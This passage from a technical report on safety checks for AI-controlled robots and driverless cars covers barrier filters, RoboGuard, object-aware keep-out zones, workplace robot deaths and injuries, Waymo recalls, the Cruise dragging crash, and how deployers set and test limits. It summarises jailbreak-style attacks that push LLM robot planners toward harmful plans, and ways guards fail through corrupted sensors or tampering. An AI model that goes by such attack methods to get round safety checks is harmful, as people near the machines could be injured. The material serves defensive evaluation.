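A quadcopter can hover at a fence, but a jet has to start turning well before it. In a level turn at speed $v$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}.$$

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn radius is about 2.4 km. A jet flying straight at the fence must therefore begin its turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

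*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a control barrier function filter on a real F-16. The pilot flew directly at a geofence while descending towards a minimum altitude. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees to turn it away from the fence, and raised its nose to keep it above the minimum altitude. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give that a filter can enforce two position limits at once, but it comes from a single test flight.

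### Writing rules from the scene

A check can catch semantic hazards only if it turns meaning into conditions a program can test. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which does this to check the steps of a robot's plan.

A designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions, objects and the routes between them. A language model then applies the rules to this map and writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over a series of steps. If there is a person in region 4, for example, the constraint might be

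$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 4}),$$

which means that the robot must never go there. Temporal logic can also express an order of events. The constraint

$$\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{corridor})\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{inspect}(\text{doorway})$$

means that the robot must not enter the corridor until it has inspected the doorway.

A conventional program then tests the plan against the constraints, one step at a time. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that does. The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instruction, which makes it much harder for a user to get the model to drop a rule.

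Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They used prompts designed to overcome the planner's own refusals. In simulation, harmful plans went ahead in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. In tests of 35 harmful instructions on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100% to 0%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

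The planner in these tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and refused almost 99% of the harmful tasks when the prompts stated them plainly. Astra refused none of Grover's tasks. The comparison is rough because Grover's instructions sound more ordinary than an order to drive into someone, and the control software differed.

#### What the proof covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but not that the language model wrote the right constraints. If the model leaves one out, a harmful plan can pass, which explains the remaining failures. Some of these failures involved complicated rules about the order of events, and others involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer that could also serve as a weapon. In one set of tests, making the model write constraints without first reasoning step by step raised the failure rate from 4.3%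 to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also works with whole steps, such as going to a region, so it does not control how fast the robot drives or how closely it passes a table. The robot still needs a motion check for both.

### Keep-out zones that depend on the object

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds limits to the motion check that depend on what the objects are. The system maps the scene with cameras, then queries a language model about the object in the gripper and each object around it. If the arm is holding a cup of water, for example, the model's answers determine whether the arm may carry the cup above a laptop, whether it should approach the laptop slowly, and whether it may tilt the cup.

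The software turns the answers into geometry. To keep water from passing above the laptop, it extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the resulting column. A function $g(x)$ equals 1 on this surface and is greater outside it, so $h = g - 1$ can serve as a barrier function. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, it has to avoid only the laptop itself.

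The software makes the arm more cautious by lowering the limit on how quickly $h$ may shrink. In one demonstration, the normal limit was $h^2$ and the cautious one was $h^2/4$. At $h = 0.4$, these limits are 0.16 and 0.04, so the cautious arm can approach only a quarter as fast.

People steered a Franka Research 3 through 40 movements with each version of the filter. The table gives the average share of time during which the arm broke at least one constraint in four of the eight set-ups:

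| Object in the gripper | Objects in the scene | No filter | Geometry only | Geometry and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop, books | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The geometric filter worked perfectly with the sponge but helped very little with the water. The zeros in the last column show that the full filter enforces its constraints, but not that the constraints are correct, because the researchers counted violations of the same constraints the filter was enforcing.

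Brunke and colleagues tested the language model separately on more than 50 known constraints. It found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At that rate, the model would add about 33 unnecessary constraints to a scene with 50 real ones, and each could cause false interventions. The researchers adjusted their prompt until the model did well on these examples, so it may be less accurate with new objects.

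The guarantee is also weaker for tilting, because the filter only penalises tilting when it chooses a command. The arm may still tilt the cup somewhat if the command calls for it. The method assumes that nothing in the scene moves except what the robot is carrying.

In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. These tasks resemble Grover's because each object is dangerous only in a particular place. A constraint that kept a knife away from a toy basket could take the same form, but Brunke and colleagues did not test one.

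### Which check catches which danger

The table below combines these results with those of the ordinary filter trials. Limits on the machine's own motion include geofences. Checks on distance and contact include barrier filters and force limits, and checks on meaning include Grover's question, RoboGuard and the semantic filter. "Tested" means an experiment supports the entry, and "inferred" means it follows from how the check works.

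| Danger | Limits on the machine's own motion | Checks on distance and contact | Checks on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess speed | Catch it (tested) | Catch it only near people or objects (inferred) | Slow the arm near certain objects (tested) |
| Leaving the workspace | Catch it (tested) | Miss it unless the boundary counts as an obstacle (inferred) | Catch it if a rule covers the area (tested) |
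| Collision | Reduce it in some trials (tested) | Reduce it, often by more than half (tested) | Stop most plans to hit someone (tested) |
| Excess force | Reduce it only by limiting speed (inferred) | Catch it if the assumed masses and body part are right (inferred) | Miss it (inferred) |
| Dangerous object | Miss it (tested) | Mostly miss it (tested) | Catch it in small trials (tested) |
| Dangerous sequence | Miss it (inferred) | Miss it (inferred) | Catch some cases (tested) |
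| False sensing | Fail if position or joint readings are wrong (inferred) | Protect less as position errors grow (tested) | Fail if the map omits the hazard (inferred) |
| Compromised checker | Fail (inferred) | Fail (inferred) | Fail (inferred) |

The whole row on excess force is inferred because the filter trials counted collisions without measuring how hard the arm hit anything.

#### False readings

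Li and colleagues warn in their survey of VLA safety that attackers can target a robot's joint measurements as well as its cameras and instructions. If a joint sensor reads 10 degrees too low, the arm can go 10 degrees past its limit even though every command passes the check. Checks on meaning also depend on sensors. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail, and that the robot's perception needs its own safeguards.

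Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases in which their code mixed different ways of measuring height, so that an order to fly 20 m above the launch point became an order to fly underground. They found that, with one autopilot, the software library linking the server to the drone gave the battery charge as a percentage, although its documentation specified a fraction. The server was supposed to bring the drone home when the charge fell to 0.25. A battery at 25% gave a reading of 25, so without a correction the drone would never have turned back.

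#### When someone tampers with the check

Any check fails if someone can change its limits or switch it off. Ramos Silva and Burke run their geofence on the server as well as the autopilot because the autopilot's fence can be off without any warning. If the server's check has an internal error, it blocks the command. In the real flights, a safety pilot could also take over by radio without going through the server.

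An intruder who fully controlled a computer on the server's private network could bypass the network protection. The server's decision log also isn't digitally signed, which makes tampering harder to detect.

The server passed all 29 of its security tests, but Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the tests themselves and ran them with a simulated drone. Six of the tests only confirm that faults found in an earlier review have not returned. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend further tests by people who did not build the server and might think of failures its designers missed.

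## Injury, crash and operating records

Accident records include dangers that nobody planned for, unlike controlled tests, where researchers set up the dangers themselves. But insurers and regulators often keep only a few sentences about each case, so judging whether a motion check would have helped takes some inference.

### Workers killed by robots

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of deaths at work for terms such as "robot" and "driverless". The search found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases and mobile in seven. In 32 cases, the robot was described as making contact with the worker while moving under its own power.

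At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions specify the maintenance task, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. All but nine of the 41 descriptions mention contact with a moving robot, so at least 15 of the maintenance deaths involved such contact.

Layne summarises several detailed investigations:

- A worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting it down, and the arm struck the worker.
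- Something tripped a light sensor by accident, and a robotic platform struck a worker.
- A moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot, looking for tools.
- A laser-guided forklift restarted while a worker was removing debris from it.

These machines apparently made movements that would have been normal with nobody there, so a kinematic check would have allowed them. A separation-distance check could have blocked them if it had detected the worker.

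But such a check is hard to rely on during maintenance. A worker on top of the robot may be outside the sensors' view, and a worker cleaning a sensor blocks it. People also switch off protections to reach the part they need to repair. Layne did not count how often this happened, although ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain.

For traditional robots, Layne advises keeping people out of the guarded area and using complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work. In a lockout, the worker disconnects the power and locks the switch so that nobody else can restore it. Lockout works even if the planner, the sensors and the motion check all fail. It may be even more important with a VLA model, because a paused arm could resume as soon as the worker clears the jam and the camera image changes.

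A motion check could most plausibly have prevented deaths caused by powered movements during ordinary work. At most 17 of the 41 deaths happened this way, and probably fewer. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 descriptions up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, perhaps because the later descriptions are more detailed. If so, some of the earlier deaths may also have happened during maintenance.

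### Injuries that workers survived

Non-fatal accidents are more varied. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

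Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A check that tracks only a person's torso has to add an arm's length to the separation distance, or it may miss an outstretched hand. The check also has to cover the gripper. The check in *ChunkVLA-AM*, for example, passes any valid command to close the gripper, even if someone's finger is inside it.

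*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims to the state's insurer for workplace injuries. About 85% involved seven or fewer days off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

Many of these injuries had nothing to do with a commanded motion. Overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting parts, accounted for 21% of claims, and falls, slips and trips for another 11%. In 445 claims (41%), an object or machine struck or caught the worker. A motion check could plausibly have prevented some of these injuries, but others may have involved dropped parts or robots with the power off. Across all claims, the robot had power in 522 and no power in 202, and the description was too vague to tell in the other 352.

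Suresh and colleagues concluded that three quarters of the claims involved "collaborative" robotic arms, but they counted applications such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative, and conventional robots do these jobs too. The claims also start in 2001, years before arms designed to work beside people became common, so the figure probably isn't the share of injuries caused by modern collaborative arms.

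#### Counts without rates

Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. Measuring how much safer the work became would require knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that manufacturing in South Korea accounted for 355 of 369 injuries to robot operators from 2009 to 2019 and used 89% of the country's industrial robots. That is roughly three times as many injuries per robot as in other industries. But factory robots may run longer or have more people around them, so the difference does not show that they are more dangerous per hour of exposure.

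These records also provide little information about AI planners. Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and the Ohio claims end in 2020, before companies began to sell robots controlled by VLA models. A worker can learn where a traditional arm will go because it repeats a programmed path, but a VLA model can generate a new path each time, which could lead to accidents that are rare in the older data.

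### Crash rates of driverless cars

Exposure is much easier to measure for cars, because operators record how far the cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

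These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Chance has a large effect on a count of three. The 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's own count. The reduction is still large, but a change of one or two percentage points between updates means little.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. This measure includes crashes without injuries, so the result does not contradict Waymo's 82% figure.

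The rates also depend on where the cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Another company could copy Waymo's motion check and still have far more crashes on unfamiliar roads.

#### A child behind a parked car

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). Two federal agencies opened investigations.

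If these speeds are right, braking removed at least 87% of the car's kinetic energy. They also show how much a slightly lower starting speed could have helped. At a constant braking rate $a$ over a distance $d$, the starting speed $v_0$ and impact speed $v_1$ satisfy

$$v_0^2 - v_1^2 = 2ad.$$

With the same braking over the same distance, a car could have stopped from $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16$ mph. A distance check that covers only detected people would not slow the car for the child until the child came into view. To slow the car earlier, the check would have to account for the possibility of someone behind the SUV.

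#### Braking for no reason

When a vehicle's check intervenes falsely, other drivers may see sudden, unexplained braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system in 2022 after more than 350 complaints of such braking. In 2024 it opened another into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after motorcyclists rear-ended two Zoox cars.

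A false intervention rate can't be calculated from complaints or rear-end crashes, because most unnecessary braking causes no crash, many drivers never complain, and an outside observer can't tell whether the planner or a separate check applied the brakes. Waymo's crash comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would at least include those in which a Waymo car braked unnecessarily and was hit from behind.

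### Recalls over feasible but dangerous movements

Waymo issued at least five recalls of its driving software between December 2025 and November 2026. All five concern movements that a car can make without breaking any kinematic limit.

In some cases, the car detected the danger but did not respond properly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that on faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that this second recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident on a road with a 40 mph limit.

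Another recall followed a crash at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the car stopped at the officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and after they passed, the car drove into the junction without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a stop signal while the officer was out of view.

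A check could guard against this by holding the car still until it detects a signal to go. Similarly, a factory machine stopped with its emergency-stop button stays off until someone resets it. But a car that misses the signal could block the junction.

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company said an update had fixed the problem, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

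#### Closed lanes on freeways

The June 2026 recall concerned cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways and continued at speed. Motor1 counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles a conflict between constraints in a barrier filter, where the penalties determine which constraint the filter relaxes.

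Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country.

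Distance checks help little here because a closed lane may be empty. Tiền Phong reports that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, so a check would have to classify these objects as signs of a closure. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision, so Waymo's crash rates do not include them.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

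Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the Cruise car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the other car hit her. When the Cruise car then hit her too, it wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

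According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car responded this way because its software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

A kinematic check would almost certainly have passed the manoeuvre. Suppose a car accelerates at 1 m/s² for the first half of a 6.1-metre movement and brakes at the same rate for the second half. Its highest speed is

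$$\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 3.05} \approx 2.5 \text{ m/s},$$

or less than 6 mph. Autoware's default limits allow almost ten times that acceleration. Lowering them would not have solved the problem, since any limit that allows a car to pull over also allows it to drag someone.

A check on separation distance would have blocked the movement if it had received the pedestrian's position. But the software had lost track of her, and a check that receives only a list of detected people cannot distinguish an empty area from one where someone is hidden from the sensors. The car had been tracking her just before the impact. If someone disappears from the sensors at that moment, the safest assumption is that they are next to the car or under it.

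#### Checking the fallback

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions because it moves the car out of traffic, but here the choice depended on a classification made from the same faulty information. Testing the manoeuvre in advance, as Pek and colleagues do with their stored escape path, would not have been enough, because such a test uses the situation before the impact, when nobody was under the car.

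After any contact that might involve a person, the car needs a new check before it moves again. One option is to keep it stationary until sensors that can see underneath it, or a person at the scene, confirm that the space is clear. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after hitting only debris, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

#### What regulators first heard

Fortune reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, omitting that it then moved again. A database entry based on that account would have recorded a successful stop. According to Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement in a meeting the morning after the crash.

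Most of the public detail comes from two reports that Cruise paid for, a redacted technical one by Exponent and a longer one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel about who knew what. Koopman (2024) bases a separate analysis on the same reports. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. This is mainly a reason for caution about the account of the companies' conduct, as the sequence of movements is much less open to dispute.

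### What companies say they run

Waymo and NVIDIA have published descriptions of the checks they designed, but these descriptions are not independent evidence that the checks work.

Waymo calls its validation layer an independent "hard backstop". But it had earlier written that the part of its main model that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them. Like the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested, the layer may miss the same hazards as the planner if it relies on those signals.

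Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". The same concern applies to the validation layer, which also uses AI and is meant to enforce traffic law. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed lanes, so the layer either accepted those paths or did not prevent them.

#### The accidents that did not happen

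Companies rarely publish logs of when their checks intervene, and accident records contain only the cases in which every protection failed. If a check blocks 100 dangerous commands and misses one, the public record may contain only the resulting crash.

A raw count of interventions would not be enough either, because all the blocked paths might have led to crashes, or nearly all might have been harmless. To estimate how many would have led to crashes, a company could replay each blocked path in a simulator and count how often it ends in a collision. Waymo already uses software called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor driving, so it may well have the tools to do this.

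#### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, hardware and software for building safety functions into robots. Its computer, IGX Thor, has a separate processor for safety functions with its own power, clock and connections. One version of the operating system also keeps safety software separate from the AI model, so a fault in the model is less likely to stop the check from running.

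NVIDIA also lists over 22,000 mechanisms for detecting faults in the chip. These could catch a memory error that corrupts a speed limit, but not a limit that an installer set too high. The developer still has to decide which movements are safe.

Another component uses cameras mounted around the workplace, which can detect people the robot's own sensors cannot. This might help when a worker is on the far side of a machine. The check then also depends on where the installer puts the cameras and whether someone later blocks their view.

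According to NVIDIA, Agility is building the system into the software that detects people around its humanoid robot, Digit. The operating system was still in early access at launch, so it had little operating history on robots. NVIDIA shares its guidance on using the computer and operating system for safety only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

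## What is disclosed, and how deployers set the checks from it

A deployer usually cannot inspect the planner or repeat the maker's tests, so the settings of a motion check depend on figures from other companies. In the earlier example of a person walking towards an arm, the separation distance was 1.19 m because the arm took 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s. Suppose that figure came from a test with an empty gripper, and the arm takes 0.5 s with a full load. The person then walks for another 0.2 s, which adds 0.32 m, and the arm travels another 0.10 m while braking. The required distance is

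$$0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.61 \text{ m}.$$

If the deployer leaves the setting at 1.19 m, and the person's reach and the sensor errors are both as large as allowed for, the arm is still moving at about 0.46 m/s when it makes contact with the person. To keep the 1.19 m setting safe, the deployer would have to limit the arm to about 0.68 m/s.

### The figures a deployer needs

| Information | Usual source | Use |
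|---|---|---|
| Stopping time and distance by load, speed and reach | Arm's handbook, then a test on site | Separation distance, margin around the workspace box |
| Joint limits, including how they change near the end stops | Arm's data sheet or controller | Limits on angle, speed and acceleration |
| Sensor error, and how far a hand can reach in before detection | Sensor's handbook | Allowances in the separation distance |
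| Delay between an event and the start of braking | Test of the whole system | Reaction time |
| Reliability of each safety function | Handbooks for the arm and sensors | Choosing which functions may protect people |
| Fallback behaviour | Handbook, then a test on site | Placing guards, planning restarts |
| Conditions of earlier tests | Reports from the developers of the model and the check | Judging which results apply at this site |

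Handbooks often give stopping figures for a few loads, speeds and arm positions. If the real load falls between two rows, the deployer should use the row for the heavier load. The figures must also be for the kind of stop that the check triggers, because the arm can travel a different distance when its power is cut at once than when it brakes under control.

The delay has to include the camera, the detection software, the network, the check and the arm's controller. In the example, every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the separation distance.

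Safety engineers grade reliability in performance levels from a to e. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level b means fewer than ten. For a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year, the chance of a dangerous failure in a year is below about 0.4% at level d and 4% at level b. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default levels in the current standard, including d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level, but only after a more thorough risk assessment.

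A performance level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. If a deployer connects a level-d laser scanner to a safety filter on an ordinary computer, the combination doesn't reach level d. The filter trials on VLA models counted collisions and did not measure how often the computer fails. A sensible arrangement is to use the filter to correct most bad commands and a separate, rated stop to protect people if the filter fails.

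The fallback needs as much attention as the limits. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping an action midway can create a new risk. For instance, if an arm freezes while pouring hot liquid, the liquid may keep flowing. The deployer needs to know whether the arm holds its pose, releases its load or loses power, and whether it can restart without a person.

Test results also depend heavily on who ran the test and how. RoboGuard's developers found that harmful plans went ahead in 2.3% of their simulated attempts. But Li and colleagues, in their survey of programs that control robots, cite another benchmark with a different model, in which one type of attack succeeded 31% of the time with RoboGuard running and another succeeded 94%. Both results may be correct, so a deployer needs to know the model version, attacks, objects and tools used in a test, as well as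 its headline rate.

### From documents to settings

A workable order is:

1. List each task, tool and load, and everyone who could come within reach, including cleaners and maintenance workers.
2. For each task, take the slowest stop, the longest delay and the largest sensor error from the documents.
3. Calculate the separation distance, permitted speed and joint margins, and record the source of every figure.
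4. Choose the component that will enforce each limit, using a rated safety function wherever a limit protects people.
5. Enter the limits, read them back from the running machine, and give the right to change them to someone who does not tune the planner.
6. Test the machine on site and replace any figure that the test contradicts.

Several calculations may limit the same speed, and the deployer has to use the lowest limit that applies. Suppose the separation calculation permits 0.68 m/s, while the contact limits permit 1.39 m/s for a free hand and 0.22 m/s for a trapped one. If a person can reach into the space and the arm could press their hand against the table, the limit is 0.22 m/s. If a fence makes that impossible, the separation limit of 0.68 m/s applies.

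The workspace box also needs a stopping margin. If the check reacts only when the measured hand position crosses the boundary, the arm in the example travels 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.25 m while braking. A box that ends 0.2 m from a walkway would therefore let the hand reach 0.15 m into the walkway. The deployer can move the boundary inwards or use a check that predicts the stop.

Reading the limits back guards against defaults that changed between software versions, as happened with Franka's rate limiter. It can also reveal unit errors. A joint speed limit of 60 degrees a second is about 1.05 rad/s, so if someone types "60" into a field that expects rad/s, the limit is too loose to have any effect.

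For a vehicle, the road surface largely takes the place of the load. Suppose a deployer assumes braking of 4 m/s², as in the earlier following-distance example, but a test on a wet local road takes 14.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. The braking rate is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 14.3} \approx 3.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

With a braking deceleration of 3.5 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s rises from 40.4 to about 48 m. Even 3.5 m/s² may be too high, because the road could be more slippery on another day.

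### Tests on the installed machine

The most useful stopping test covers everything from sensor detection to standstill. The tester triggers the sensor with a test object while the arm runs its real program at full speed, well extended and carrying its heaviest load. A camera or an external position sensor measures the time and distance the arm takes to stop. Timing only from the stop command would leave out the detection delay.

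The tester should repeat the stop, use the longest result rather than the average, and add a margin to it. If ten stops under the same conditions take between 0.44 and 0.50 s, there is about a one-in-eleven chance that the next one will take longer than 0.50 s. The deployer also needs to repeat the test at intervals, because brakes wear, and after any change of tool.

#### Deliberately bad commands

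To test the check, the tester sends it bad commands directly. Prompting the planner to produce them is a poor substitute, since it may refuse or never produce the fault being tested. The first runs should be at low speed with nobody in reach. According to IBF Solutions, the current robot standard requires a reduced-speed function for this and other purposes, with a limit of at most 250 mm/s.

| Deliberate fault | Result to look for |
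|---|---|
| Target 1 cm outside the box, then 1 cm inside | The check stops only the first |
| Hand inside the box, elbow outside | The check stops the motion if it claims to cover the elbow |
| Sudden jump between two action chunks | The arm does not jerk |
| Angle in degrees where the check expects radians | The check rejects the command |
| Late, missing or repeated commands | The arm stops within the stated time |
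| Covered camera, or one that keeps sending an old image | The arm slows or stops |
| Path towards a padded dummy | The arm stops before contact, or touches it within the force limit |
| Check program shut down during a motion | The arm stops |

The same test should include safe commands close to each limit, to show whether the check stops commands it should allow. Varying the commands matters more than repeating them, because a fixed program normally gives the same answer to the same command. If the check stops every one of 300 varied and independent bad commands, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of commands of that kind. The result does not cover kinds of fault that the tester did not try.

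Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random points in a task at which to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with an approved plan for ending the action. This can reveal problems that a test from one starting pose would miss, such as an arm that stops safely when empty but drops a part halfway through a lift. The deployer should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

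### Logs and model updates

A useful log records, for each intervention, the original command, the command that reached the motors, the rule that caused the change, the measured state and the time. It should also record the versions of the model, the check and the settings. Without the original command, nobody can replay the case to find out whether the check prevented harm or interrupted safe work.

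It is also useful to record the size of each change. Trimming a speed by 1% and reversing a movement both count as interventions, but only the reversal is likely to leave the arm far from its planned position.

As in the driving trials, a new model can change how well an unchanged check works. Li and colleagues used ROSClaw, which tests robot actions against a safety envelope, and found that some language models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others. A deployer who changes models could therefore rely on the check far more than before without noticing any new accidents.

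After an update, the deployer can first run the new model on recorded scenes with the motors off and count the commands the check would have changed, then run the bad-command tests and a supervised trial. Suppose the check intervened 20 times per 100 hours before the update and 45 times in the 100 hours after it. If interventions occur independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8. An increase of 25 is a good reason to go back to the old model until someone has examined the new interventions.

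A fall in interventions also needs an explanation. The new model may be safer, or someone may have disconnected a sensor or loosened a limit. Deployers can tell these cases apart by repeating a few known bad commands.

### What robot makers have to provide

The main international standard for industrial robots has two parts, both revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the arm and its controller. Its chapter on the instruction handbook has separate clauses on stopping, singular poses, cybersecurity, functional safety and replacement parts. A mandatory annex covers measuring stopping time and distance, so a deployer can reasonably ask for these figures and the conditions under which they were measured.

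ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the arm's maker does not know what tool the arm will carry or what task it will do. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal, and the information its users need. An installer who adds a gripper can therefore use the arm's stopping figures only as a starting point.

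The two parts also avoid the misleading term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be tested for work beside people. An arm sold as collaborative can still be dangerous if, for example, it holds a knife.

Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their controls usually need only level b. Most industrial robots belong to Class II. Deployers need to know the class before they rely on an arm's built-in stop.

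The standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover a household arm like the one in Grover's knife test. It also excludes robots that must keep their balance, such as humanoids, which may fall over if a safety system cuts their power. Carole Franklin of A3, a US trade group that works on robot standards, told ZDNet Korea that work on a separate standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, officially began in May 2025 and that publication is targeted for around May 2028. Until then, deployers of humanoids have to work out a safe fallback without a dedicated standard.

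#### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets legal requirements for machinery sold or first used in the EU. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Older guides may give the original date of 14 January, which was changed by a correction that IBF Solutions lists.

The Regulation requires instructions to cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse, remaining risks and the protective measures users must take. They must also give the essential characteristics of tools that users may fit and a safe way to clear a blockage. The instructions for clearing blockages could help prevent maintenance deaths like those Layne describes, if workers receive and follow them.

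The list does not specifically mention stopping distance, sensor error or planner reliability, but it has detailed rules on noise. Makers must publish noise levels above 70 decibels, along with the measurement uncertainty, the method and the machine's operating conditions. Stopping figures would be much more useful to deployers if makers published them with the same details, and a buyer can ask for this in the purchase contract.

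A motion check sold independently may itself fall under the Regulation, which defines safety components to include software that serves a safety function, if a company sells it independently and its failure would endanger people. A developer who publishes a research filter may not have designed it as a safety component, so an installer should not assume that it meets the legal requirements.

The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Many model updates that increase the number of dangerous commands would not meet this definition, so deployers should retest after every update.

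#### Standards and amendments still in motion

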